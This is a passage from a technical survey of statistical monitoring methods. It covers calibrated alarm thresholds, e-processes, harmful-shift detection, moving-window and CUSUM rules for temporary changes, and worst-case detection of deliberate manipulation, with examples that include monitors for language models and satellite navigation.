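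*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests, a method that can be applied to a monitor with a tolerated false-alarm rate r.

1. List the candidate thresholds from highest to lowest before looking at the calibration runs.
2. For each candidate, take as the hypothesis to reject that its true false-alarm rate is above r.
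3. Count the false alarms in n healthy runs. The p-value is the probability of seeing that number or fewer if the true rate were exactly r, which the binomial distribution gives exactly.
4. Start from the highest threshold and certify each one whose p-value is at most 0.05. Stop at the first failure.

The operator can then use any certified threshold, normally the lowest. In this invented example there are 100 healthy runs and r is 10%:

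| Threshold | False alarms in 100 runs | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0 | 0.00003 | certified |
| 5.5 | 1 | 0.0003 | certified |
| 5.0 | 4 | 0.024 | certified |
| 4.5 | 6 | 0.117 | stop |

The usual correction for testing many hypotheses divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, each would need a p-value below 0.0025, which allows two false alarms in 100 runs instead of four. Testing in order avoids this correction. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), which uses the method to decide how much of a language model's stored context to discard, explains that certifying any unsafe setting requires certifying the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with a probability of at most 5%. The argument fails if the operator tries several sequences and keeps the best one, unless they correct for the choice or collect new runs.

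Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a version with two thresholds on an image classifier that rejects unfamiliar inputs. It had to reject at most 5% of familiar images and keep a second error rate below 1%, with 90% confidence in both. It exceeded a limit in about 10% of random splits of the data, as designed, and rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection.

The guarantee covers only runs like those in the calibration set. In *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*, it holds for an equal mixture of the calibration tasks, but not for each task separately or for a different mixture in deployment. Similarly, if an agent monitor is calibrated mostly on short tasks, its guarantee no longer applies when users start sending long ones.

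### How many healthy runs are enough?

If none of the n healthy runs raises an alarm, the p-value for the hypothesis that the false alarm rate is at least r is (1 − r)^n. It falls below 0.05 at 29 runs for a rate of 10%, 59 runs for 5% and 598 runs for 0.5%, which is roughly 3 divided by the rate. If one run raises a false alarm, a 5% rate requires 93 runs instead of 59.

An operator could treat each day of a monitor that never stops as a run. Certifying a 5% limit on the daily chance of a false alarm would then take 59 days without one, and the days would have to be independent.

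A weaker guarantee needs fewer runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) examines conformal risk control, among other methods. This method keeps the false-alarm rate at or below r on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With k false alarms in n healthy runs, it requires (k + 1)/(n + 1) to be at most r, so 19 runs with no false alarms are enough for a 5% limit. But the operator has only one calibration set, and the rate it leads to can be above the average. If the threshold is the highest value seen in 19 healthy runs, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%.

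### Monitoring several channels at once

Monitoring more statistics creates more chances for a false alarm. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) monitored a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) for damage during further training. Wang ran two CUSUMs, one for increases and one for decreases, on each of five statistics of the model's internal representations, and the monitor raised an alarm as soon as any of the ten did. The chance that at least one CUSUM raises a false alarm is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the statistics depend on one another. Wang therefore aimed for 0.5% per CUSUM to keep the total at most 5%.

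Wang calibrated the thresholds on two healthy runs and tested them on a third, rotating the runs so that each was the test run once. With two calibration runs, the observed false-alarm rate of a CUSUM can only be 0, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to support a claim of 0.5%. If neither run has a false alarm, the binomial formula shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 78%. Showing that it is below 0.5% would take 598 runs without a false alarm for one CUSUM, and 1,058 for all ten with 95% confidence overall.

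The monitor detected every damaged run within 60 training steps, but it raised a false alarm on the held-out healthy run in all three rotations, at steps 60, 460 and 450 of 600. The healthy runs differed by more than the noise within each run. One statistic was 814.2 in one run and about 813 in the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Measuring each statistic relative to its value at the start of the test removed one false alarm and left two, at steps 140 and 240. In a synthetic check with 12 independent channels and two calibration runs, the combined false-alarm rate was 98.5%.

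An operator could reduce the number of healthy runs needed by calibrating the ten CUSUMs as one monitor. The operator would first fix the ratios between their thresholds on separate data, then raise or lower all ten thresholds together, counting a healthy run as a false alarm if any CUSUM fires. The certificate then applies directly to the combined 5% rate, and 59 healthy runs without an alarm are enough. This also accounts for any overlap between the channels, which adding their separate rates ignores.

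### Betting against the baseline

The other approach uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. When nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 at whatever step someone decides to stop. Suppose the operator stops when the e-process first reaches 1/α. If that happens with probability P, the expected value at stopping is at least P/α. Since the expected value cannot exceed 1, P is at most α, a result known as Jean Ville's inequality. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to 5%.

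One way to build an e-process without knowing the baseline is to replace each score with a conformal p-value, which depends only on the score's rank. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard construction. If m of n healthy scores are larger than the new one and none are equal, the p-value is (m + u)/(n + 1), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With 99 healthy scores, three of them larger, the p-value lies between 0.03 and 0.04.

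These p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent scores from one distribution are exchangeable. The result holds whatever the distribution of the scores, because each new score is equally likely to take any rank. If each new score joins the comparison set after its p-value is computed, successive p-values are also independent.

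A conformal test martingale tracks the money of a bettor who bets that the p-values are not uniform. The bettor starts with one coin and stakes everything at each step. Prinster and colleagues use bets that multiply the money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. This factor averages 1 over uniform p-values, so the bet is fair. With ε = −1 the factor is 1.5 − p, so the money grows when scores are unusually high.

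Suppose the bettor starts with one coin and the first three p-values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. The factors are 0.9, 1.2 and 0.6, which leave the bettor with 0.65 coins. Then a change pushes the p-values to about 0.05, and each new score multiplies the money by about 1.45. The total passes 20 coins on the tenth score after the change. Because the factor never exceeds 1.5, even the most extreme scores would take eight steps to turn one coin into more than 20.

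Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a deployed system. Xie considers it hard to justify for language models, since users adapt to earlier responses and tools create feedback loops. Scores within one agent run may also vary systematically by step, for example because later steps have a longer context. Whole runs are often more plausible as the exchangeable units. The evidence also weakens after a change, because each new score joins the set that later scores are compared with. Once this set holds 100 scores from before the change and 100 from after it, the p-values are spread between 0 and 0.5, even if every score after the change is higher than every score before it.

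Bets can also be based on a model's range of probabilities instead of on ranks. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, give an example in which an agent tries to move right, and a model puts its chance of success between 65% and 85%. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair under every probability in that range, because its expected factor is at most 0.995. If wind raises the true chance to 95%, the money grows by a geometric average of about 4.6% per step and would take around 67 steps to reach 20. For a broad class of models that specify ranges of probabilities, Kurečka and colleagues prove that for every rule with the same guarantee, there is a betting rule that never alarms later.

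### Restarting the bet

Losses during a long healthy period can greatly delay the detection of a later change. Under uniform p-values, a bettor who always uses the factor 1.5 − p loses about 4.4% per step in the long run, even though each bet is fair on average. After 1,000 healthy steps, a typical bettor has about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ coins. If a change then brings p-values of 0.05, reaching 20 coins takes about 130 steps, compared with 9 for a bettor who starts at the change. Prinster and colleagues spread the money over the three values of ε and let it move between them, which slows the loss.

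Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, instead start a new e-process at every step and add them up. This generalises the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. The argument for that statistic's ARL requires only fair bets, so raising an alarm when the total reaches 1/α still guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α. If each bet multiplies the money by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1, the total follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with that factor in place of the likelihood ratio.

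For example, suppose a classifier's chance of error is at most 10% at each healthy step, whatever happened before. A bet can multiply the money by 4 after an error and by 2/3 after a correct answer, because the mean factor is then at most 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. If the error rate jumps to 40%, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.31 per step, so reaching a threshold of 10,000 takes about 30 steps, to first order. ADWIN needed about 90 steps for the same jump, but it can be used without knowing the healthy rate. A designer who does not know the error rate after the change can average the totals from several different bets, and the ARL bound still holds.

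Shin and colleagues also describe a CUSUM version, which takes the largest of the restarted e-processes instead of their sum. A threshold of 1/α is higher than this version needs, as it is for ordinary CUSUM. Finding a lower one requires good knowledge of the baseline, so they recommend the sum when that knowledge is missing.

They demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning or losing margin in each basketball game. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average margin was −1 or lower before the change. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the rule detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

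The framework requires a description of healthy behaviour that excludes the changes worth detecting. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends it to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class, such as detecting any change in a mean without knowing its starting value.

### The price of never raising a false alarm

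A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm is much stronger than a limit on the ARL. If that chance is at most 5%, at least 95% of healthy streams never produce an alarm, so the ARL is infinite.

Restarted e-processes can meet the stronger limit if their starting values add up to at most 1. Their expected total at any stopping time is then at most 1, so Ville's argument applies again. But e-processes that start late must have very small starting values. For example, if the e-process that starts at step j has a starting value of 1/(j(j + 1)), the starting values add up to 1, and the e-process that starts at step 1,000 has a starting value of about one millionth.

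In the running example with a shift of 1, the log-likelihood ratio grows by 0.5 per step. Under the stronger limit, to first order, reaching a threshold of 20 takes 34 steps for a change at step 1,000 and 61 steps for one at step 1,000,000. An e-detector with an ARL of 10,000 takes about 18 steps in both cases. Shin and colleagues note that the delay under the stronger limit typically grows with the logarithm of the change-point, so it has no upper bound. The stronger limit suits a task of known length or a costly, irreversible response. The ARL is a more practical target for a monitor that runs for years and whose alarms prompt a quick check.

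### Comparing calibrated thresholds with e-processes

Schirmer and colleagues compared single calibrated thresholds with two e-process monitors on language-model outputs. In one test, two models solved mathematics problems while a separate model estimated, after each step, the probability that the solution was correct. The calibrated thresholds raised an alarm when this probability fell below a fixed level, and flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps on average. The e-process monitors caught at least as many wrong solutions, but much later.

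One of the e-process monitors exceeded its false-alarm limit on the weaker model when the limit was 5% or 10%. These monitors use calibration data to estimate the signal's distribution at each step. Errors in those estimates can make a supposedly fair bet profitable on healthy runs, which may explain the excess. On harmful conversations, all the monitors stayed within their limits, and the thresholds again raised alarms earlier. The method with the most detections differed between the two datasets.

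The task in these tests is to decide whether a short run is bad, which favors a fixed threshold calibrated on complete runs. The results are weaker evidence about detecting a change in a long stream. Both methods still need representative healthy data, and Wang makes the same point about e-processes for the ten-channel monitor.

### Alarms for harmful shifts only

A change in the scores may be harmless. For example, if a medical system starts being used on more young patients, whose risks are easier to predict, the new data are no longer exchangeable with the old data. A conformal martingale can then raise an alarm even though the predictions have improved.

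Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor the model's average loss instead, such as its error rate. They assume only that the loss is bounded and that the observations are independent. They compute an upper confidence bound on the original loss from labelled data held back during development. In deployment, they update a lower confidence bound on the loss that is valid at all steps at once. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. If the loss has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities.

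If the distribution drifts, the lower bound applies to the average loss since deployment, which responds slowly to late changes. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 30%. The average since deployment takes more than 3,300 further steps to pass 15%, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe a version for change detection, which starts a separate test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection rule to the same problem, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in loss.

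Tracking the loss requires the correct answers, which may arrive months later or not at all. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input. Its estimates are often poor, so they use them only to separate inputs with large errors from the rest. On labelled data, they choose a cutoff that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of wrongly flagged inputs below 20%. The monitor then tracks how often the predicted error exceeds the cutoff.

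Amoukou and colleagues guarantee a limit on false alarms by assuming that flagged inputs with small true errors do not become more common in deployment. They do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. Their method also cannot detect a change in the correct answers when the inputs stay the same, because the second model receives only the inputs.

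They compared the cutoff with averaging the estimated errors. In thousands of artificial shifts on four tabular datasets, the cutoff detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The average detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison is somewhat loose because they determined which shifts were harmful separately for each method, using its own version with true errors. To test natural shifts, they trained income classifiers on US census data from single states in 2014 and applied them to other states and years, with the shift at step 3,300. The cutoff detected 48% of the harmful shifts, at step 3,727 on average, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Missing about half the harmful shifts is a large weakness, but the average detected only 1% of them.

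Prinster and colleagues keep the conformal martingale but change the p-values. Suppose half the patients in the comparison set are young, but 80% of new patients are. Giving each young patient's score four times the weight of an older patient's makes the comparison set match the new population. The p-values are then uniform again if the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. WATCH uses a second martingale, computed only from the inputs, to determine when to start adapting the weights.

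Comparing the two martingales also helps to diagnose an alarm. In simulations based on predicting sepsis from age, a mild shift towards younger patients caused no alarm. A shift to patients much older than those in the training data caused one, because no reweighting of the old scores could represent them. When the relation between age and risk changed, the weighted martingale raised an alarm while the input-only one stayed low, which points to a change in the outcomes rather than in the patients. Prinster and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on real data, and argue that tracking the loss directly tends to be slower.

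A later version of the paper corrected the theory, because earlier versions had left out a key assumption called bag sufficiency (a bag is the set of observations without their order). According to the paper, the correction does not affect its practical and experimental claims. In deployment, the weights are estimates too, and the false-alarm bound holds only if they are right. Wrong weights may therefore cause an alarm even if the model's predictions are as good as before.

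## How long should the window be when the change is temporary?

A rule for detecting a persistent change can wait to raise an alarm, because each new score adds evidence. If the change is temporary, scores after it ends add no more evidence. A rule that hasn't raised an alarm by then will probably miss the change, and its next alarm will be false.

Expected delay is a poor measure for temporary changes. Suppose a rule with an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 steps catches 90% of temporary changes, after 10 steps on average, and misses the rest. If the delay is counted until the next alarm, even a false one, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,009 steps. The missed changes account for 1,000 of those steps, and the average rises as false alarms become rarer. Averaging over only the detected changes is also misleading, because a rule can have a short average delay if it catches only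 the easiest changes.

### Detection before a deadline

A late alarm is still useful when people can clean up after the change, as with water contamination, but in other applications it has no value. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of aircraft navigation during landing, where standards specify a maximum time to alert, a worst-case probability of missing a fault, and a worst-case probability of a false alarm over a given period.

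Sokolov and colleagues turn these requirements into an optimisation problem. They consider rules whose local false-alarm probability over m steps is at most α, and seek the one with the highest probability of detecting the change before it ends. This detection probability is taken at the least favourable change-point and averaged over the plausible durations. The operator chooses m, which need not equal the duration of the change.

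Tartakovsky and colleagues use a stricter version that also assumes the worst possible past scores, as Lorden's criterion does for delay. They report that nobody had found the best rule for a change with a fixed duration longer than one step, even in the limit of very rare false alarms.

It is still possible to calculate a limit that no rule can exceed. Suppose there has been no alarm so far, and a change of d steps begins. Whether the rule alarms in those d steps amounts to a test of d baseline scores against d changed ones. If d is at most m, this test has a false-alarm probability of at most α. For the running example, the most powerful such test compares the sum of the d scores with a limit. Its probability of detection is

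Φ(δ√d − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability α.

For α = 5%, this gives at most a 72% chance of detecting a shift of 1 that lasts 5 steps, and at most 94% if it lasts 10. For α = 0.1%, these limits fall to 20% and 53%. Any rule that keeps false alarms rare will therefore often miss brief, moderate changes.

### Matching the window to the duration

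A moving average of w scores has a standard deviation of 1/√w. When a change of d steps ends, the window contains either d or w changed scores, whichever is smaller, so the mean of the average has risen by δ·min(d, w)/w. In the average's own standard deviations, this lift is

δ·min(d, w)/√w.

For a shift of 1 that lasts 25 steps, it gives:

| Window w | Changed scores in the window | Lift (standard deviations of the average) |
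|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 25 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.5 |

Lengthening the window helps until w = d because it adds changed scores. Beyond that, it adds only baseline scores, which reduce the lift. The maximum lift, at w = d, is δ√d, and it falls to half that when w is 4d or d/4. A longer window only increases the delay in detecting a persistent change (about L√w/δ steps), but it can cause a temporary change to be missed entirely.

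If the alarm limit is L standard deviations, a temporary shift of size δ must last at least (L/δ)² steps for even the matched window to reach the limit on average. This is also the length of the shortest usable window for a persistent change. With L = 3 and δ = 0.5, it is 36 steps.

The same calculation works for an EWMA. Its lift at the end of the change is δ(1 − (1 − λ)^d)/√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is largest when λ is about 1.26/d, or about 0.05 for a change of 25 steps. With the best λ, an EWMA reaches about 90% of the lift of a matched moving average.

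In practice, a window that is too long is usually worse than one that is too short, although the lift formula treats them alike. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* gives simulated probabilities of detecting a shift of 0.5 before it ends. The limits keep the chance of a false alarm in any 20 steps at about 1%, which corresponds to an ARL of about 2,000.

| Rule | Limit L | Change lasts 20 steps | 40 steps | 50 steps |
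|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, w = 10 | 3.13 | 24% | 47% | 55% |
| Moving average, w = 20 | 2.94 | 32% | 64% | 75% |
| Moving average, w = 50 | 2.79 | 11% | 59% | 84% |
| EWMA, λ = 0.05 | 2.95 | 26% | 68% | 81% |

For changes of 20 and 50 steps, the window that matches the length of the change does best. When the change lasts 50 steps, a window of 20 still detects 75% of changes, compared with 84% for the matched window. When the change lasts 20 steps, a window of 50 detects only 11%, compared with 32% for the matched window, although the mismatch is the same factor of 2.5.

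The difference arises because a shorter window has more chances to detect the change. During a change of 50 steps, a 20-step window is full of changed scores at 31 steps, and noise can push the average over the limit at any of them. A window longer than the change doesn't contain all the changed scores until the last step before the deadline.

A long window does less harm if detection still counts after the change ends. A 50-step average keeps all the scores from a 20-step change for another 30 steps after it ends. CUSUM loses the evidence sooner. With k = δ/2, its sum tends to fall after the change as fast as it rose during it, so the evidence is gone after about as many steps as the change lasted.

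### Rules for different knowledge of the duration

If the change lasts only one step, the rule has to detect it from a single score, so the natural choice is a plain threshold on each score. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* credits Pollak and Krieger (2013) and Moustakides (2014) with proving that this rule has optimality properties in this case.

Sokolov and colleagues derive three other rules, each of which raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio of the most probable temporary change to no change is high enough. The form of the rule depends on what the operator knows about how long the change lasts.

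If the change is known to last for w scores, the rule is the finite moving average (FMA) test. It sums the log-likelihood ratios of the last w scores and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit. For normally distributed scores, this is the same as setting a limit on an ordinary moving average, so the operator doesn't need to know the size of the shift.

The classical FMA test cannot raise an alarm until it has w scores. Sokolov and colleagues suggest a modified version that can raise one sooner, using the scores received so far. At each early step, it adjusts the limit so that, under the baseline, the sum is as likely to exceed it as a full-window sum is to exceed the usual limit. For normal scores, this means the average of the first n scores must reach L/√n.

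If the operator knows only that the change lasts at most w steps, the principle gives the window-limited CUSUM. This rule raises an alarm when the sum of the log-likelihood ratios over the last k scores reaches a limit for any k from 1 to w. In the CUSUM example with ten invented scores, the ordinary CUSUM reached 5.1 at step 10 by summing over six scores. With w = 5, the window-limited version reaches only 4.1. But ruling out longer changes also removes some false alarms, so the limit can be lower for the same false-alarm probability. The window-limited version takes more computation, because the monitor has to rerun the CUSUM recursion over the last w scores at each step.

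If nothing is known about how long the change lasts, a test that allows for an unknown end raises its alarm at the same step as ordinary CUSUM when there is one stream of scores. The most probable temporary change may already have ended, so the test statistic is the highest value CUSUM has reached so far. This running maximum first crosses the limit when CUSUM does.

With several streams, it matters that a change is temporary, because the change may end in one stream before it reaches another. *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021) considers a pollutant cloud passing over a field of sensors. By the time the last sensor responds, the first sensor's CUSUM may have returned to zero. Watson and colleagues therefore add up each sensor's highest CUSUM value so far instead of its current one. However, a chance peak also stays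 in the total permanently, so false alarms become more likely the longer the monitor runs without a restart.

Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov proposed a more flexible version of the window-limited CUSUM, in which the limit depends on how many scores are in the sum. If the limits for all the shorter sums are too high to reach, only the full-window sum can raise an alarm, and the rule becomes the FMA test. According to Tartakovsky and colleagues, choosing the limits to minimise the worst-case probability of a miss only matches the FMA test's performance as false alarms become very rare. There is therefore little reason to use the more complicated rule if the duration is known.

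### Setting the limits

The next value of the ordinary CUSUM statistic depends on the past only through its current value, so designers can calculate its false-alarm and detection probabilities numerically to any precision. They generally have to use simulation for rules with a fixed window, but Sokolov and colleagues prove upper bounds on the false-alarm probability of these rules.

Let q be the probability that a full-window sum exceeds the limit at a given step. The local false-alarm probability of the modified FMA test over m steps is at most 1 − (1 − q)^m, the value it would have if the sums were independent. Because the sums overlap, high values tend to cluster, so fewer stretches of m steps contain one.

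With a window of 5 and m = 10, the bound was 8.1% when the simulated probability was 4.9%. The bound for the window-limited CUSUM also multiplies over all the shorter sums and is much looser, at 4.1% when the simulated probability was 1.0%. An operator who relied on that bound would set the limit too high and miss more changes than necessary, so the bounds are mainly useful where a guarantee is essential.

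### A duration that varies at random

Tartakovsky and colleagues found an optimal rule for changes of random duration. They assume that a change in progress ends after each step with probability ρ, so its duration has a geometric distribution with mean 1/ρ.

An alarm on the j-th changed score is in time only if the change lasts at least j steps, which has probability (1 − ρ)^(j − 1). Each further step of delay therefore multiplies the chance of success by 1 − ρ. This turns the task into minimising an exponential cost of delay, which H. Vincent Poor had already solved. The solution is a modified CUSUM:

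new sum = max(0, old sum) + log Λ + log(1 − ρ).

The last term is negative, so each step needs slightly more evidence than in ordinary CUSUM to increase the sum. For ρ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.105 per step, which for δ = 1 is equivalent to raising k from 0.5 to about 0.605. With δ = 0.4, a shift of 0.4 adds only 0.08 per step on average, less than the penalty, so the sum tends to fall even during the change. Such a change usually ends before there is enough evidence to detect it.

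The proof has a small gap. Poor's result applies to rules with a given ARL, and the proof treats the limit on the local false-alarm probability as equivalent to a particular ARL. The two are only approximately equivalent, so a slightly better rule could exist under the local limit. The difference is negligible when false alarms are rare.

In simulations with a shift of 2, a mean duration of 10 steps and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any 20 steps, the modified CUSUM detected 61% of the changes in time. In a separate comparison with the same settings, ordinary CUSUM detected 61.2% and the modified version 61.8%. The FMA test with a window of 10 detected 50%. When durations follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 10, about half of the changes last seven steps or fewer, and the window is too long for these.

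The FMA test detected more changes than the modified CUSUM when every change lasted exactly as long as the FMA test's window. For a shift of 1.2 lasting 10 steps, it detected 55% and the modified CUSUM detected 47%. The FMA test also did better when the designer had greatly overestimated the shift, because its limit doesn't depend on the assumed shift. When both rules were designed for a shift of 2 but the true shift was 1, it detected 25% and the modified CUSUM detected 17%. For these reasons, Tartakovsky and colleagues chose the FMA test to find faint satellite streaks in telescope images, although it isn't the optimal rule in their theorem.

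### Simulations with an unknown duration

Sokolov and colleagues compared CUSUM, the window-limited CUSUM and both FMA tests for a shift of 1 lasting 5 to 10 steps, with all durations equally likely. The window-limited CUSUM had a window of 10, the longest duration, and the FMA tests had a window of 5, the shortest. The table shows the percentage of changes each test detected before the change ended, at the least favourable change-point. It also includes the plain threshold and the upper limit Φ(δ√d − z), both calculated from the formulas above and averaged over the same durations.

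| False-alarm probability over 10 steps | Approximate ARL | Plain threshold | CUSUM | Window-limited CUSUM | FMA | Modified FMA | Limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 195 | 36 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.1 | 66.3 | 85 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 13 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 38.4 | 41.8 | 65 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2 | 12.9 | 17.3 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 36 |

The modified FMA test did best at 5% and 1%, and the window-limited CUSUM did best at 0.1%. The two FMA tests have the same form once the first window is full, so the modified version has an advantage mainly for changes near the start of monitoring. At 5%, the FMA tests were better for the shortest changes and the two CUSUMs were better for the longest.

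The duration of the change affects detection more than the choice among these four rules. Sokolov and colleagues repeated the comparison for changes lasting 7 to 15 steps, measuring the false-alarm probability over 15 steps. At a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, the window-limited CUSUM detected 33% of these changes, up from 17% in the earlier comparison. The best and worst of the four rules differed by only about four percentage points in either comparison. The plain threshold detected far fewer changes than any of them.

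The simulations also support the choice of windows. The window-limited CUSUM did better with a window of 10 than with 5, while the modified FMA test did better with 5. The FMA test always uses its full window, so a long window dilutes a short change. The window-limited CUSUM can use a shorter sum within its window, so a long window does little to worsen its performance.

Noonan (2023), in *Online change-point detection for a transient change*, reaches similar conclusions with a more lenient deadline. An alarm counts if it comes within 2d − 1 steps of the start of a change of d steps, so it may come after the change has ended. Noonan compares three rules at an ARL of 500, for a shift of 1 lasting 10 steps and a shift of 0.5 lasting 20:

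- a moving sum, with windows from half to twice the true duration
- a window-limited CUSUM with a minimum as well as a maximum duration, set at half and twice the true one
- ordinary CUSUM.

The moving sum detected the most changes when its window exactly matched the duration of the change. When the two differed more than slightly, it detected fewer changes than the window-limited rule, which detected more than ordinary CUSUM. Noonan therefore recommends the window-limited rule when the size of the shift is known, unless the operator can guess the duration closely.

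In Noonan's example, the size of the change isn't known because it differs between events. Operators of floating oil rigs test equipment by raising the pressure to a level that varies between tests and holding it, typically for 50 to 100 time units. After removing the effect of the waves, Noonan used a moving sum to locate three tests in each of two recordings. The plots shift the moving sum back by one window, so in one of them it seems to cross the limit before a test begins. A live monitor would have raised the alarm one window later than plotted.

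### Running several windows at once

An operator who doesn't know how long the change will last can also run several moving averages with different windows and raise an alarm when any of them exceeds its limit. A few windows are enough, because with windows of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, any duration from 5 to 80 steps is within a factor of √2 of one of them, and that window gives at least 84% of the best possible lift.

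As with several channels, each extra window can raise its own false alarms. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the windows. If the chance of a false alarm at each step must be at most 0.1%, a single window needs a limit of 3.09 standard deviations, while five windows at 0.02% each need 3.54. Since the matched lift grows with √d, a change then has to last about 31% longer to reach the limit.

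Dividing the false-alarm probability equally among the windows sets the limits higher than necessary when the windows overlap heavily, because neighbouring averages often raise the same false alarm. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* tests every window length from 21 to 50 steps together, with one common limit. In simulations, a limit of 3.27 kept the chance of a false alarm in 20 steps at about 1%, compared with 2.94 for a single window of 20 steps. Dividing the probability equally among the 30 windows would have required a limit of nearly 4.

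For a shift of 0.5, this bank detected 24% of changes lasting 20 steps, 69% of those lasting 40 and 81% of those lasting 50. A window of 20 alone detected 32%, 64% and 75%, and a window of 50 alone detected 11%, 59% and 84%. The bank is slightly worse than a window that matches the length of the change, but better than one that is poorly matched. It would probably have detected more of the shortest changes if it had included windows shorter than 21.

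Using the same limit for every window also causes more false alarms from short windows than from long ones, because short averages vary faster and so have more independent chances to cross the limit. In Noonan's simulations, a limit of 2.5 standard deviations gives an ARL of about 400 for a window of 10 and about 1,450 for a window of 50. If long and short changes matter equally, the short windows should have higher limits.

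CUSUM is already a bank of this kind, in which an average of n scores triggers an alarm when it reaches k + h/n. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this limit is 5.5 standard deviations of the average for a single score, 3.4 for 5 scores, 3.2 for 10, 3.5 for 25 and 5.5 for 100. It is lowest at n = h/k, which is 10 here, so CUSUM is most sensitive to changes of about that length. An operator can make it most sensitive to longer changes by lowering k and raising h.

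*Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* recommends a single EWMA when the duration is unknown, because it performed about as well as the bank and is easier to update. With λ = 0.05, the EWMA detected 26%, 68% and 81% of the same changes. This comparison favours the EWMA, because its equivalent window of 39 steps lies well within the range of durations tested. For a shift of 2 lasting 5 steps, the EWMA's lift is 2.8 standard deviations, just below its limit of 2.95. A 5-step average has a lift of 4.5, well above its limit of 3.54 in the five-window bank. The bank is worth using, despite the higher limit it needs to control false alarms, when the plausible durations range from a few steps to many dozens.

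## How well do these rules detect deliberate, time-limited manipulation?

The results so far assume that the size, timing and length of a temporary change do not depend on the monitor. Someone who manipulates a system on purpose chooses all three, and may know which detection rule is in use. Average performance over plausible durations is then a poor guide, because the manipulator may choose an atypical one. The defender needs a worst-case guarantee that covers every manipulation above a stated size and length.

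CUSUM can guarantee a limit on the average detection delay because raising a score never lowers its running sum. If a manipulation raises every score by at least 0.5, even by varying amounts, the alarm comes no later than it would for a steady shift of 0.5. A CUSUM designed for that shift, with an ARL of 10,000, takes at most 49 steps on average to raise the alarm, whenever the manipulation begins. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection in Systems and Signals with Unknown Transients* extends the approach to wider sets of changes that vary over time.

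A manipulation may end before CUSUM reaches its alarm threshold, so the defender also needs an upper bound on the chance of missing it. The finite moving average (FMA) test, which sums the evidence in a fixed-length window, provides one. If the manipulation lasts at least as long as the window, at some step the window holds only manipulated scores. The chance of a miss can't exceed the chance that the sum at that step stays below the FMA threshold, and earlier scores don't affect that sum.

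In the running example, a 25-step window with a limit of 3.88 standard deviations of the average keeps the chance of a false alarm over 1,000 steps to about 5%. A manipulation that shifts the scores up by at least 1 for 25 steps or more raises the average of a full window by at least 5 of these standard deviations, so the test misses at most 13% of such manipulations.

### Deadlines in satellite navigation

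*Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS* (Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues, 2017) proves this bound for any kind of change and applies it to satellite navigation. Reflections from buildings, radio interference and deliberate false signals (spoofing) can cause large position errors, and safety standards set a deadline for warning the user. A monitor counts as unavailable if its guaranteed miss probability is above the permitted level, so a loose bound can rule out a monitor that would have performed well.

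In one worked example, the receiver measures signal strength once a second and must warn the user within six seconds. The permitted chance of a false alarm is 1% per minute, which puts the FMA limit at 3.59 standard deviations of the six-second average. The disturbance lowers the signal by 2.7 baseline standard deviations, which lowers the six-second average by 6.6 of the average's own standard deviations. The probability of a miss is then guaranteed to be no more than about 0.1%.

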